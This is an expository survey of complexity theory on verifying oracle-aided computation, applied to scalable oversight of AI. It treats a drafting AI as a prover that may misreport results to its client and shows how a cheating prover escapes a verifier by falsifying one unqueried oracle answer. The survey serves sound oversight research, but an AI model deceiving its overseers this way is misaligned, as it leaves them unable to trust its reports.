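# Efficient verification of oracle-aided computation: why it is impossible in general, and the assumptions that make it possible

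## What it means to verify a computation that consults an oracle

Research on verifying computation looks for ways to check a result without redoing the work behind it. The need arises whenever one party runs a long calculation for another. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the example of SETI@home, which sent chunks of radio telescope recordings to volunteers, whose home computers searched them for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could report "nothing found" without running the search. The project could repeat every search itself, but then the volunteers would save it no work. Since the 1980s, theorists have designed protocols that check results without this repetition, and these protocols work very well for calculations made up entirely of ordinary program steps.

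Many procedures also include steps that specify a question but get the answer from outside the procedure. For example, a company reviewing a contract asks a lawyer, a drug developer sends a molecule to a laboratory, or a researcher looks something up on the web. It is much harder for a checker to save work on these procedures than on ones without such steps.

### Oracles and the computations that use them

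An oracle is a source of answers that the parties can query but whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Formally, it is a function from bit strings to answers, and in the simplest case each answer is a single bit for yes or no. For example, a lawyer who reads a clause and replies "acceptable" or "not acceptable" can be modeled as an oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses the examples of a toxicity test on a molecule and a physician's judgment about a medical record. A function always gives the same answer to the same question, but a lawyer might not, and real sources differ from the model in other ways too.

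An oracle-aided computation is a procedure with public, fixed steps, some of which query an oracle and use its answer. In the usual notation, $D^f(x) = 1$ means that the procedure $D$, run on input $x$ with oracle $f$, outputs "yes". A checker knows $D$ in advance but not the oracle's answers, and obtaining them may take most of the work.

Suppose a clinic's protocol is to order a blood test and, if it is positive, order a scan of the organ it points to. This is an oracle-aided computation with two queries. The second query is adaptive because it depends on the answer to the first. Queries are nonadaptive if they can all be written down before any are answered. Some verification protocols are less efficient for adaptive queries, because misreporting an early answer changes which questions should come later.

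### The contract example

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) motivates the subject with a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Human judgment decides what such a text means, and errors as small as a misplaced comma have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. In a simplified version of this example, a procedure takes a contract of 1,000,000 clauses, asks a lawyer one yes/no question about each ("Is this clause acceptable?") and combines the answers by a fixed rule. The answer $a_i$ is 1 if the lawyer finds clause $i$ acceptable and 0 if not. The rule comes in three versions.

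| Version | The procedure returns "yes" if | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| AND | every clause is acceptable | $a_1 \cdot a_2 \cdots a_{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$ |
| Parity | the number of acceptable clauses is odd | $\sum a_i$ is odd |
| Majority | most clauses are acceptable | $\sum a_i > 500{,}000$ |

The questions are identical in all three, and nonadaptive. The versions differ in how far the output hangs on any single answer.

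Under AND, one bad clause in an otherwise good contract changes the output from "yes" to "no". Naming a bad clause is enough to show that the output is "no", since a single question to the lawyer can confirm that it is bad, but no single clause can show that the output is "yes".

Parity has no such shortcut in either direction, because changing any one answer changes the output, whatever the other 999,999 are. It is a useful example because it is the extreme case of a result that depends on every answer, though it is not a realistic way to review a contract.

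When the margin is wide, many answers can change without affecting the majority. If 700,000 clauses are acceptable, any 199,999 answers could change and the output would still be "yes". If only 500,001 are acceptable, changing a single answer can flip the result.

### Provers and verifiers

The prover claims a result and may lie. The verifier is the weaker party, and decides whether to accept the claim. In the contract example, the prover could be the AI system that drafted the contract and now claims that the procedure returns "yes", and the verifier could be the client who has to sign. Both know the contract and the procedure, and both can ask the lawyer questions. The prover and verifier exchange messages, and the verifier may choose its messages at random so that the prover cannot prepare for them. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced such exchanges, called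 interactive proofs, in 1985.

A protocol has completeness if an honest prover gets a true claim accepted with high probability. If the lawyer would approve all million clauses and the AI system follows the protocol, the client should accept. A protocol has soundness if a cheating prover gets a false claim accepted only with small probability, whatever it sends. If clause 481,516 is unacceptable, the correct answer under AND is "no", and the client should reject a claim of "yes" however the system argues for it. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a client can accept every claim for perfect completeness or reject every claim for perfect soundness. A client can get both by ignoring the prover and asking the lawyer about all the clauses, but this saves the client no work.

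The probability in the definition of soundness comes from the verifier's random choices. The bound must hold for every false claim, including one an adversary picked because it is hard to catch. Repetition makes the bound small. If a cheating prover survives one run with probability at most 1/2, it survives all 20 independent runs with probability below one in a million.

Statistical soundness holds against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, while computational soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Theorists call a protocol with statistical soundness a proof and one with only computational soundness an argument. For example, suppose the AI system sends the client a 256-bit fingerprint of its list of a million answers, computed with a public hash function, and must later reveal entries that match the fingerprint. There are far more possible lists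 than fingerprints, so some different lists share a fingerprint. A prover that could find two such lists could switch from one to the other after learning which entries the client wants to see. With a good hash function, finding such a pair would take more computation than any real prover could do. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, similarly describes a guarantee that a false statement either has no proof that passes the check or has only proofs that are practically impossible to find.

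Verification is succinct if the verifier checks the claim with much less time and far fewer oracle queries than the computation needs. For example, the client might need to ask the lawyer only a few hundred questions instead of a million. A protocol is doubly efficient if, in addition, the honest prover does little more work than the computation itself. If a calculation takes an hour on a server, a doubly efficient protocol might take the server several hours and the client a few seconds. A protocol that kept the server busy for centuries would be useless, even if the client had almost nothing to do. Formally, the prover's time can be any polynomial in the time of the computation, so even a prover that squares the work qualifies.

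### Running time and oracle queries

The efficiency of a verifier that can consult an oracle depends on both its running time and the number of queries it makes. The standard model counts each query as one step, as though the lawyer answered as fast as a processor adds two numbers. This is fine for measuring the verifier's own running time, but it leaves out the time the lawyer takes to answer. A computer can combine a million yes/no answers by any of the three rules in well under a second. If the lawyer needs an hour for each answer, collecting them takes a million hours, or 500 years for one lawyer working 2,000 hours a year.

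A limit on running time alone would therefore not stop the verifier in the contract example from asking the lawyer about every clause. Protocol designers normally let the verifier run for about as long as it takes to read the input. Here the input is a contract with a million clauses, and the verifier could ask about all of them in that time. So *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) adds to its definition of a doubly efficient protocol the requirement that the number of the verifier's queries grow more slowly than the size of the computation. The paper also lists time and queries in separate columns when it compares protocols.

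The same holds whenever answering a query uses up something that faster hardware does not replace. For example, testing whether a drug candidate binds to its target takes a physical sample and laboratory time. For AI models trained on human feedback, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the human judgments needed as the number of queries the verifier makes, because an actual person answers each one.

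The prover also needs oracle answers, about a million of them in the contract example. If it had to pay the lawyer for each one, the protocol would only shift the cost from the verifier to the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that training has given the model enough information about human judgment to predict most answers itself, so only the verifier's queries need to be counted. The prover's answers are then predictions, which may be wrong even when nobody is lying.

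### What is possible without an oracle

When the computation makes no oracle queries, doubly efficient proofs with statistical soundness exist for a wide range of tasks. Theorists had known since the early 1990s that a fast verifier can check any computation that fits in a moderate amount of memory, but the honest prover in those protocols needed time exponential in the memory, or worse. Goldwasser and colleagues first presented a protocol with an efficient prover in 2008. It treats the computation as a circuit of logic gates, with size $S$ (the number of gates) and depth $d$ (the longest chain of gates from input to output). The honest prover runs in time polynomial in $S$, and for an input of length $n$ the verifier runs in time $n \cdot \mathrm{poly}(d, \log S)$. The verifier can therefore quickly check a large computation that splits into many parallel parts, but not one that is a long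 chain of steps, each waiting for the one before. The circuit must also have a short description, since the verifier has no time to read every gate. Later protocols loosened the restriction on depth for computations with limited memory. The newest protocol, from *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), covers every computation that uses polynomial memory and runs in time up to $n^{O(\log n)}$, which eventually exceeds any polynomial. Its verifier still runs in time polynomial in $n$.

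If computational soundness is enough, the computation can have any depth. Kilian's 1992 protocol achieves this, and *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first succinct argument. The prover writes a probabilistically checkable proof, a long text formatted so that a reader who checks a few random places will probably notice if the claim is false. It sends the verifier only a fingerprint of this text. The verifier then picks some random places, and the prover reveals the text there with evidence that it matches the fingerprint. The only cryptographic assumption is a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Micali removed the exchange of messages by having the prover derive the random places from a random oracle, a function whose answers are independent random bits, fixed once and for all.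 The result is a short certificate that anybody can check later. Apart from a small amount of time to process the claim itself, the checking time is polylogarithmic in the running time of the computation, meaning a fixed power of the logarithm. For a trillion steps, the logarithm to base 2 is about 40, and its cube is 64,000. Only the protocol uses this random oracle; the computation being verified never consults it. Practical versions replace the oracle with a cryptographic hash function, on the conjecture that this is safe.

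### Does the saving survive an oracle?

Suppose a program replaces the lawyer in the contract example and needs an hour of machine time per clause, so that the whole procedure takes a million machine hours. With a protocol like Kilian's or Micali's, the client could check the output for all three versions, including parity, in little more time than a computer takes to read the contract. The task has the same structure as before, but the client now has the program's text instead of a person to ask. The question is whether any of this saving remains when the lawyer replaces the program again, and in particular whether the client can check the output with far fewer than a million questions.

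The question has become urgent because of work on AI oversight. Language models carry out tasks too long for a person to check in full, yet somebody has to judge the results before relying on them or using them to train the next model. If the task involves a long contract, an expert might have to read it carefully to produce the training label for a single example. The search for ways to supervise such work with less human effort is called scalable oversight. Interactive proofs seem suited to this, with the model as prover and a person as verifier, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the classical methods require a mathematically precise definition of the task, and human judgment is available only as a black box. They propose a form of debate in which two models argue opposing claims before the verifier, while Chen, Kalai and Xi look for protocols that need only one model. Each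 approach has to assume something extra, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (the ROM is the random oracle model), proved that succinct verification with a single prover is impossible for oracle-aided computations in general.

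## Why proof methods for ordinary programs stop working when an oracle is added

The doubly efficient proofs for ordinary programs, including the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, rely on the sumcheck protocol. It lets a verifier check a sum with a huge number of terms by evaluating the function being summed at a single point. That point normally lies outside the range of the sum, and if the function is an oracle, the verifier has no efficient way to find its value there.

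### The sumcheck protocol on a small sum

The product $x_1 \cdot x_2$, where each variable can be 0 or 1, equals 1 when both variables are 1 and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all four cases is 1. The prover claims that the sum is 1, and the verifier must check this without adding up the four terms. Both work modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, so 15 becomes 1.

In the first round, the prover keeps $x_1$ as an unknown $X$ and sums over $x_2$. This gives $X \cdot 0 + X \cdot 1 = X$, so it sends $g_1(X) = X$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1)$ equals the claimed sum and then picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 5. The prover must now show that the terms with $x_1 = 5$ add up to $g_1(5) = 5$. In the second round, it keeps $x_2$ as the unknown and sends $g_2(X) = 5X$. The verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 5$ and picks another random number, say 3. The product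 at the point $(5, 3)$ must now equal $g_2(3) = 15 = 1$ modulo 7, which the verifier can check itself by computing $5 \cdot 3$.

The table compares this run with one in which the prover claims a sum of 2.

| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 1 | 2 |
| First polynomial | $g_1(X) = X$ | $g_1(X) = 2X$ |
| Check of $g_1(0) + g_1(1)$ | $0 + 1 = 1$, passes | $0 + 2 = 2$, passes |
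| Value at the random choice 5 | 5 | $10 = 3$ |
| Second polynomial | $g_2(X) = 5X$ | $g_2(X) = 3X$ |
| Check of $g_2(0) + g_2(1)$ | $0 + 5 = 5$, passes | $0 + 3 = 3$, passes |
| Value at the random choice 3 | $15 = 1$ | $9 = 2$ |
| Verifier's own value of $5 \cdot 3$ | 1, so it accepts | 1, so it rejects |

The lying prover has to send a false first polynomial, because the true one would fail the first check. The verifier only accepts polynomials of degree at most 1 here, and two different ones agree at no more than one number. Each random choice therefore lets the lie survive with probability at most 1/7, so the lie survives both rounds with probability at most 2/7. With 20 variables, the sum has 1,048,576 terms, but the verifier needs only 20 rounds and one evaluation of the function. Modulo the larger prime $2^{31} - 1$, a lie then survives with probability below one in 100 million.

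To use sumcheck on a program, the parties first translate it into polynomials. In a logical formula, for example, AND becomes a product and NOT turns $X$ into $1 - X$. The polynomial agrees with the formula on zeros and ones, but it also has values at other numbers, such as 5. The verifier can compute these values because it has the text of the formula.

### The last step with an oracle

Now let an oracle $f$ replace the product, as in the contract example. Twenty bits are enough to number a million clauses, so let $f(x)$ be the lawyer's answer about clause $x$, with 0 for unused numbers. The sum of $f(x)$ over all $x$ is the number of acceptable clauses, which determines the answer to the AND, parity and majority versions. If sumcheck worked here, the client would need the lawyer only at the last step.

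In the two-variable case, the last step calls for the value of $f$ at $(5, 3)$. The lawyer can answer questions about clause 01 or clause 10, but there is no clause $(5, 3)$. The value does exist mathematically, because exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with $f$ on zeros and ones. Modulo 7, its value at this point is

$$f(0,0) + 2f(0,1) + 4f(1,0) + f(1,1).$$

If $f$ is the product, this gives 1, as before. But a verifier that does not know $f$ needs all four answers, since each one changes the total. With 20 variables, it needs all 1,048,576 answers, unless one of its random choices happens to be 0 or 1.

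The prover knows the answers and could supply the value, but this would not protect the verifier. The lying prover in the table needs the value at $(5, 3)$ to be 2, so it would report 2.

### Relativization

A theorem relativizes if it still holds when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. A proof relativizes if all its steps still work in that setting. Baker, Gill and Solovay introduced this test in 1975 for the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They constructed one oracle that makes the answer yes and another that makes it no. A relativizing proof would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so no such proof can settle the question.

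The theorem that IP equals PSPACE relativizes in only one direction. IP is the class of yes/no problems with interactive proofs, in which a prover of unlimited power can convince a polynomial-time verifier that the answer is yes. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in IP is also in PSPACE because a computer can go through all possible conversations one at a time, reusing its memory, and calculate the best possible prover's chance of success. This argument relativizes because the computer can make the same oracle queries as the verifier. The converse, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, is Shamir's theorem from 1990, and it does not relativize. Its proof uses sumcheck and breaks down at the last step when an oracle is added.

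This failure rules out only one technique. The proof of Shamir's theorem relies on the computation's internal steps, but another proof might not. A much stronger claim is that the theorem itself is false relative to some oracle. In that case, no proof that treats the oracle as a black box can establish the theorem.

### Is there no marked string?

Shamir's theorem, which says that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, is false relative to some oracles, and theorists knew this before he proved it. In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, Sipser and Fortnow (1988) constructed an oracle relative to which some problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, has no interactive proof. Every problem in coNP is also in PSPACE, so the theorem fails relative to that oracle.

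A simple example is an oracle that answers "yes" for marked strings and "no" for all others. The problem is to decide whether no string of length $n$ is marked. Any marked string of that length is a certificate that the answer is "no". This is the AND version of the contract example if the marked strings are the unacceptable clauses.

Suppose a protocol's verifier makes at most 1,000 queries, and let $n = 20$. If no string is marked, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. There are 1,048,576 strings, so in this case there is at least one that the verifier queries with probability below 0.1%. Now mark that string. The correct answer changes to "no", but a cheating prover can send what the honest prover would send if no string were marked. The verifier behaves differently only if it queries the marked string, so it still accepts with probability above 66%,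 and the protocol is not sound.

A single oracle can defeat every verifier in this way. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser prove this in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, using the mirror image of the problem above, whether all strings of length $n$ are marked. They take the possible verifiers one by one. For each, they choose a new length $n$, so large that $2^n$ far exceeds the number of queries the verifier makes, and set the oracle's answers at that length so that the verifier gets the problem wrong. The argument does not depend on the number of provers, and they prove the same result for several provers that cannot communicate with each other.

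An oracle built to defeat every verifier may look contrived. Bennett and Gill suggested in 1981 that random oracles are a fairer test, and that whatever holds for almost every oracle (with probability 1 if a coin toss decides whether to mark each string) also holds without one. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) refuted this by proving that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle, although they are equal without one. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the number of marked strings of length $n$ is odd, as in the parity version of the contract. Changing whether a single string is marked changes the correct answer, even if the verifier rarely queries that string, so at every large enough length the verifier is wrong for more than a third of all oracles. There are infinitely many lengths, and the probability that a verifier is right at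 all of them is zero.

A random oracle marks about half of all strings, so deciding whether no string is marked becomes trivial, and the proof for coNP needs a different problem. That problem uses $2^{n/2}$ disjoint blocks, each made of $n/2$ strings of length $n$, and the task is to decide whether no block is fully marked. The average number of fully marked blocks is one, but about 37% of random oracles have none and about 37% have exactly one. A verifier that makes few queries cannot reliably tell these two cases apart. Hence, relative to almost every oracle, coNP contains problems that have no interactive proofs.

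This result shows that PSPACE is not contained in IP for a random oracle, but some later papers state it backwards. Barbara and colleagues, for example, describe it as a proof that IP is not contained in PSPACE for a random oracle. Chang and colleagues point out at the start of their proof that IP is contained in PSPACE for every oracle.

Probabilistically checkable proofs, on which Kilian's protocol rests, run into a similar problem. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Fortnow considers the question of whether any string is marked. If the strings have length 100, a marked string is a certificate for "yes", and a verifier that reads all 100 bits can confirm it with one query. Suppose the verifier reads only 10 bits of a proof, in whatever format, and makes at most 1,000 queries. For any fixed coin tosses, the 10 bits can take 1,024 different values, so across all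 possible proofs the verifier can query at most 1,024,000 of the $2^{100}$ strings. There is therefore some string that, for almost all coin tosses, no proof can make the verifier query. If only that string is marked, no proof can make the verifier behave much differently than it would with no marked string. In general, Fortnow lets the verifier read about $n^k$ bits and asks about strings of length $n^{2k}$.

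Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, proved a similar limit for random oracles and for a verifier that reads excerpts from a debate between two opposing provers. A verifier that reads the whole debate loses no power, whatever the oracle.

### Checking one step at a time

In the early 1990s, theorists disagreed about which part of these proof systems fails when an oracle is added. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani blamed local checkability, the property that a full record of a computation is correct if every small part of it is correct, so a checker can look at a few entries at a time. They showed that this property fails relative to some oracles if the checker runs in logarithmic time. Fortnow objected that such a checker fails only because it has no time to write out a long query. He showed that local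 checkability holds for every oracle if the checker can instead point to where the query already appears in the record. He concluded that the algebra fails, and supported this by proving that IP equals PSPACE again if the oracle also provides the values of its polynomial extension.

The contract example fits Fortnow's view. Each entry in a record of the review is either a step of arithmetic, which the client can redo, or an answer from the lawyer, which the client can confirm by asking one question. So the client can check any entry, but has no efficient way to find the false one.

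A protocol by Chang and colleagues works with every oracle, but it may need many repetitions to catch a false claim. The prover states what the computation looked like halfway through. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one half, asks for the midpoint of that half, and continues until a single step is left, which it checks with at most one query. If the prover's claim is false, at least one half must contain an error at every stage, so some sequence of coin tosses leads to a false step. But for a computation of $2^{20}$ steps, the verifier may have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and would need around a million repetitions to be reasonably sure. With sumcheck, a prover that lies about the sum gets caught almost every time.

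### Problems beyond feasible computation

The classical oracle results concern problems far beyond feasible computation. The verifier runs in time polynomial in $n$, but the question is about $2^n$ strings, too many for any computer to go through when $n = 100$. With any oracle, a problem that can be solved in polynomial time is in IP, because the verifier can run the procedure itself. The classical results therefore do not settle whether a verifier can check a feasible computation faster than by repeating it.

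A client with a million-clause contract needs a finer comparison between the number of queries $t$ that the computation makes and the number that the verifier makes. The results about IP also assume statistical soundness, so they do not rule out arguments like Kilian's. The counting argument works even when $n$ is small, as the example with 1,000 queries and a million strings shows. Chiesa and Liu later turned it into bounds in terms of $t$ for probabilistically checkable proofs, and Barbara and colleagues did the same for arguments.

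### Proofs for quantum computations

Quantum computing has examples of both possible outcomes when a known proof does not relativize. BQP is the class of yes/no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. An ordinary computer may be far too slow to repeat such a computation, so its owner needs another way to check the result. BQP lies inside PSPACE, so by Shamir's theorem every problem in BQP has an interactive proof. The prover in that proof writes the quantum computation as an exponentially large sum and runs sumcheck on it, which takes much more power than a quantum computer has. In 2018 Mahadev found a protocol whose prover is an efficient quantum computer, but it has only computational soundness. It is still unknown whether a protocol with one efficient quantum prover can achieve statistical soundness.

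*A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, relative to any classical oracle, every problem in BQP has an interactive proof with several provers that cannot communicate (the class MIP). The construction starts from an exponentially long text that describes the quantum state after each step of the computation. A quantum state on $n$ bits assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each string of $n$ bits. The text stores the amplitudes so that the verifier can look up any one of them, or draw a string with the correct probability, by reading a number of entries proportional to $n$.

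To check a step, the verifier draws a string $x$ and compares the amplitude of $x$ after the step with the amplitude the step should have produced. If the step makes no query, the verifier looks up at most four earlier amplitudes to do this. If the step queries the oracle, it flips the sign of the amplitude of $x$ when $f(x) = 1$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the verifier needs one earlier amplitude and the value of $f(x)$. Unlike in sumcheck, the oracle can answer this query, because $x$ is an ordinary string of zeros and ones. Two provers then replace the text. The verifier asks one prover for all the entries it wants to read and the other for one of these entries, chosen at random, and rejects if their answers disagree.

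With a single prover, by contrast, there is an oracle relative to which some problem in BQP has no interactive proof, even if the prover has unlimited power (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*). The problem is to decide whether one function is correlated with the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can solve it with a few queries, but no single prover can convince an ordinary verifier that makes only polynomially many. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) extends the result to problems that a quantum computer can solve without error. Several provers help partly because a single prover sees the whole conversation and can adapt each reply to it, whereas provers that cannot communicate must give consistent answers without knowing what the others were asked.

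Aaronson and colleagues propose relativization as a proxy for prover efficiency. The sumcheck proof for BQP turns the quantum computation into a sum and discards its structure, which they see as closely related to why the prover needs so much power. A protocol that works with any oracle must instead follow the computation's steps as they are, and a prover that has just carried out those steps might be able to do this efficiently. Aaronson and colleagues hoped that a relativizing proof with a single prover would lead to an efficient one. Bouland and colleagues have since ruled out this approach by showing that any single-prover protocol for BQP must contain something that does not relativize, such as a cryptographic assumption.

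Whether a protocol relativizes is also an imperfect guide to whether its prover is efficient. The protocol of Aaronson and colleagues relativizes, but its provers appear to need far more power than a quantum computer has. The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum has an efficient prover for ordinary programs, but it does not relativize because it depends on sumcheck.

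## A verifier that skips queries can be fooled: the impossibility proof

Suppose a procedure makes $t$ oracle queries and a client wants to check its output with only $v$ queries, where $v$ is much smaller than $t$. A cheating prover can carry out every step correctly but lie about the oracle's answer to one query. If the output depends on that answer, the prover's claim is false, and the client will probably never make the query that would expose it. Barbara and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem about random oracles. The contract example illustrates the main idea, and the AND rule gives the simplest proof.

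### One bad clause in a million

Under the AND rule, the procedure returns "yes" only if the lawyer accepts all $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ clauses. The client knows the text of the contract but not the lawyer's opinions, so it has to allow for both a clean world, where the lawyer accepts every clause, and a flawed world, where the lawyer rejects only clause $i$, which is equally likely to be any of the $t$ clauses.

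Suppose a protocol lets the verifier make at most $v$ oracle queries, and completeness and soundness each fail with probability at most 1/3. The earlier argument about marked strings gives a lower bound on $v$ by comparing what happens in the two worlds when the prover claims "yes".

1. In the clean world the claim is true, so the client accepts an honest prover with probability at least 2/3.
2. In the flawed world, the cheating prover runs the honest prover's program, and whenever the program asks about a clause, it supplies the answer "acceptable". The client therefore receives the same messages as in the clean world and, with the same coin tosses, can behave differently only after asking about clause $i$.
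3. Nothing in the clean world singles out clause $i$, so the client's questions include it with probability at most $v/t$. The client therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least $2/3 - v/t$, and soundness requires this to be at most 1/3.

Hence

$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{v}{t} \le \frac{1}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \ge \frac{t}{3}.$$

For a million clauses, the client has to ask at least 333,334 questions.

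The true bound is higher, because step 3 subtracts the full $v/t$ even though some of the runs that ask about clause $i$ would have ended in rejection anyway. Of the runs in which the client accepts in the clean world, at least a fraction $1 - v/t$ do not ask about clause $i$ and end the same way in the flawed world. The client therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least $\frac{2}{3}(1 - v/t)$, which is at most 1/3 only if $v \ge t/2$, or 500,000 questions. The prover's help does not lower this number, because the client can reach it alone by asking about 500,000 clauses at random, rejecting if the lawyer rejects any of them, and otherwise accepting with probability 2/3. If both error probabilities have to be at most 1%, the same calculation gives about 990,000 questions.

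### Parity and a random oracle

The AND argument depends on an unusual lawyer who accepts either every clause or all but one. If the lawyer decided each clause by tossing a coin, the procedure would return "no" except with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the client could reject every claim of "yes" without reading it. This matters because Barbara and colleagues measure completeness and soundness as averages over a random choice of oracle, as earlier work on such arguments does, so a protocol that fails only for a few very rare oracles still counts as sound.

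The parity rule makes the same attack work for typical oracles. Suppose coin tosses decide the lawyer's answer about each clause, and call the list of answers $f$. Flip the answer about one randomly chosen clause $i$, and call the new list $f'$. The two lists have opposite parities, so a claim about the parity that is true for $f$ is false for $f'$.

Suppose the lawyer's true answers are $f'$. The cheating prover picks a clause $i$ at random and pretends that the answers are $f$, which differs from $f'$ only at clause $i$. It claims the parity of $f$ and runs the honest prover's program, flipping the lawyer's answer whenever the program queries clause $i$. For example, if the true answers for four clauses are 1, 1, 1, 1, the correct claim is "even". If the prover picks clause 2, it claims "odd" and behaves as an honest prover would if the answers were 1, 0, 1, 1. A client that asks only about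 clauses 1, 3 and 4 finds nothing wrong.

Two facts about coin tosses complete the proof. The first is that $f'$ is just as random as $f$. For any fixed $i$, flipping entry $i$ pairs each possible list with another that is equally likely. The prover therefore succeeds against ordinary random oracles, not only rare ones.

The second is that $f$ is independent of $i$, so even the entire list $f$ gives no information about which entry differs from the truth. The honest prover's messages depend only on $f$, its own coin tosses and the client's messages, so they give no information about $i$ either. The client's questions therefore include clause $i$ with probability at most $v/t$. The calculation from the AND rule then shows that $v$ must be at least $t/3$, and the more careful count gives $t/2$.

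Barbara and colleagues use a slightly more complicated problem. They divide the $t$ answers into $n/2$ blocks, where $n$ is the length of the input. The prover has to state the parity of every block, and the cheating prover gets one wrong. They also count differently, setting aside all the places that the verifier queries with probability at least $p$. There are at most $v/p$ of these. With 1,000 queries and $p = 1\%$, at most 100,000 of the million places are set aside, and a lie about any of the others goes unnoticed with probability above 99%. This method gives a smaller constant than 1/3, but the conclusion for large $t$ is the same.

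### The two theorems

Barbara and colleagues prove one theorem about the number of queries and another about the length of the proof. Both use the notation $o(t)$ for any quantity whose ratio to $t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows. For example, $\sqrt{t}$ is $o(t)$, but $t/2$ is not.

The theorem about queries concerns deterministic computations, which simply follow their steps, like the procedures in the contract example. For every time bound $t$ (apart from some pathological functions), there is a problem that a procedure with a random oracle can solve in $t$ steps, but for which no argument exists whose verifier makes only $o(t)$ queries. In symbols,

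$$\mathrm{DTIME}^{O}[t] \not\subseteq \mathrm{NARG}^{O}[v = o(t)],$$

where $O$ is the random oracle, DTIME$[t]$ is the class of problems that a computer can solve in about $t$ steps, and NARG is the class of problems with noninteractive arguments, in which the prover sends a single message. The verifier's running time and the length of that message can be any polynomial in $t$. The trivial protocol, in which the verifier runs the procedure itself, needs $t$ queries, so nothing beats it by more than a constant factor.

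The theorem about length concerns nondeterministic computations, which check a proposed solution that somebody else has to find. There is a problem whose solutions a procedure can check in $t$ steps, but for which no argument has a proof of length $o(t)$, even if the verifier makes a number of queries polynomial in $t$:

$$\mathrm{NTIME}^{O}[t] \not\subseteq \mathrm{NARG}^{O}[\text{length} = o(t)].$$

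The trivial protocol here is to send the solution, which has at most about $t$ bits.

Suppose, for example, that a contract has $t$ optional provisions, so there are $2^t$ possible drafts. The lawyer answers $t$ questions about each draft, and a draft passes if all $t$ answers are favorable. The prover claims that at least one draft passes. It can prove this by sending such a draft, which takes $t$ bits, and the client can confirm it by asking the lawyer $t$ questions. Making the proof much shorter than $t$ bits is difficult.

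Fortnow's counting argument about short proofs applies here too. Let $t = 1{,}000$, and suppose the proof has 500 bits and the client asks at most a million questions. For any fixed coin tosses, all possible proofs together lead to fewer than $2^{520}$ questions, but there are $2^{1000}$ drafts, so for almost every draft, no proof would make the client ask about it.

Suppose no draft passes with a particular lawyer. We pick a draft $w$ at random and change the lawyer's answers about $w$ so that it passes. The claim is now true, so the honest prover must have a proof that the client usually accepts. But the client almost certainly does not ask about $w$, so it would also have accepted this proof before the change, when the claim was false. A cheating prover can produce the proof by running the honest prover's program and pretending that $w$ passes. Barbara and colleagues explain the intuition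 that the verifier cannot make meaningful queries without a long proof to guide it.

This proof needs a step that the parity proof does not. Flipping an answer twice restores the original oracle, but making $w$ pass overwrites the old answers, which can't be recovered from the new oracle. Each resulting oracle comes from exactly $2^t - 1$ oracles with no passing draft. Because this number is always the same, making $w$ pass turns a random oracle with no passing draft into a random oracle with exactly one. The honest prover has to handle oracles with exactly one passing draft, since they make up about 37% of all oracles.

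A false claim is possible only for the roughly 37% of random oracles that have no passing draft. A client that ignored the proof and accepted 90% of the time would therefore accept a false claim for only about 33% of all oracles, which just meets a limit of 1/3. The impossibility proof requires the two error probabilities to add up to less than about 37%, but the 2024 version of Barbara and colleagues' paper sets both to 1/3 in its final statement of the result. The main conclusion still holds because the impossibility proof works with smaller constants, such as 10% each.

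### Interaction, longer proofs and limits on computing power

Interaction does not help the client, because the cheating prover can answer random challenges without preparing its replies in advance. It runs the honest prover's program during the conversation, passes it each challenge, and alters only the answer about clause $i$. Until the client asks the lawyer about that clause, the conversation is identical to one with an honest prover. Barbara and colleagues extend both theorems to interactive arguments in this way, with the total length of the prover's messages in place of the length of the proof.

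They also considered turning any conversation into one long text that lists the prover's replies for every possible sequence of the verifier's coin tosses. This shortcut fails because the text would take too long to write. If the verifier tosses 1,000 coins, an honest prover would need to work out $2^{1000}$ conversations. A cheating prover that imitated the honest one would need just as long, and computational soundness offers no protection against a prover that runs that long, so there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore has to deal with the conversation directly.

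Longer proofs do not reduce the number of queries either. The prover could send the client all million answers, but the client still could not tell whether they match the lawyer's opinions. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* that a wrong answer can change the outcome while every ordinary step of the computation remains valid.

This also explains why Kilian's protocol stops working. When a program replaces the lawyer, a false answer contradicts some step of the program, and the protocol's random checks will probably reveal the contradiction. A false oracle answer creates no such contradiction for the checks to find. The fingerprint ties the prover to one list of answers, but a cheating prover can choose a false list before computing the fingerprint.

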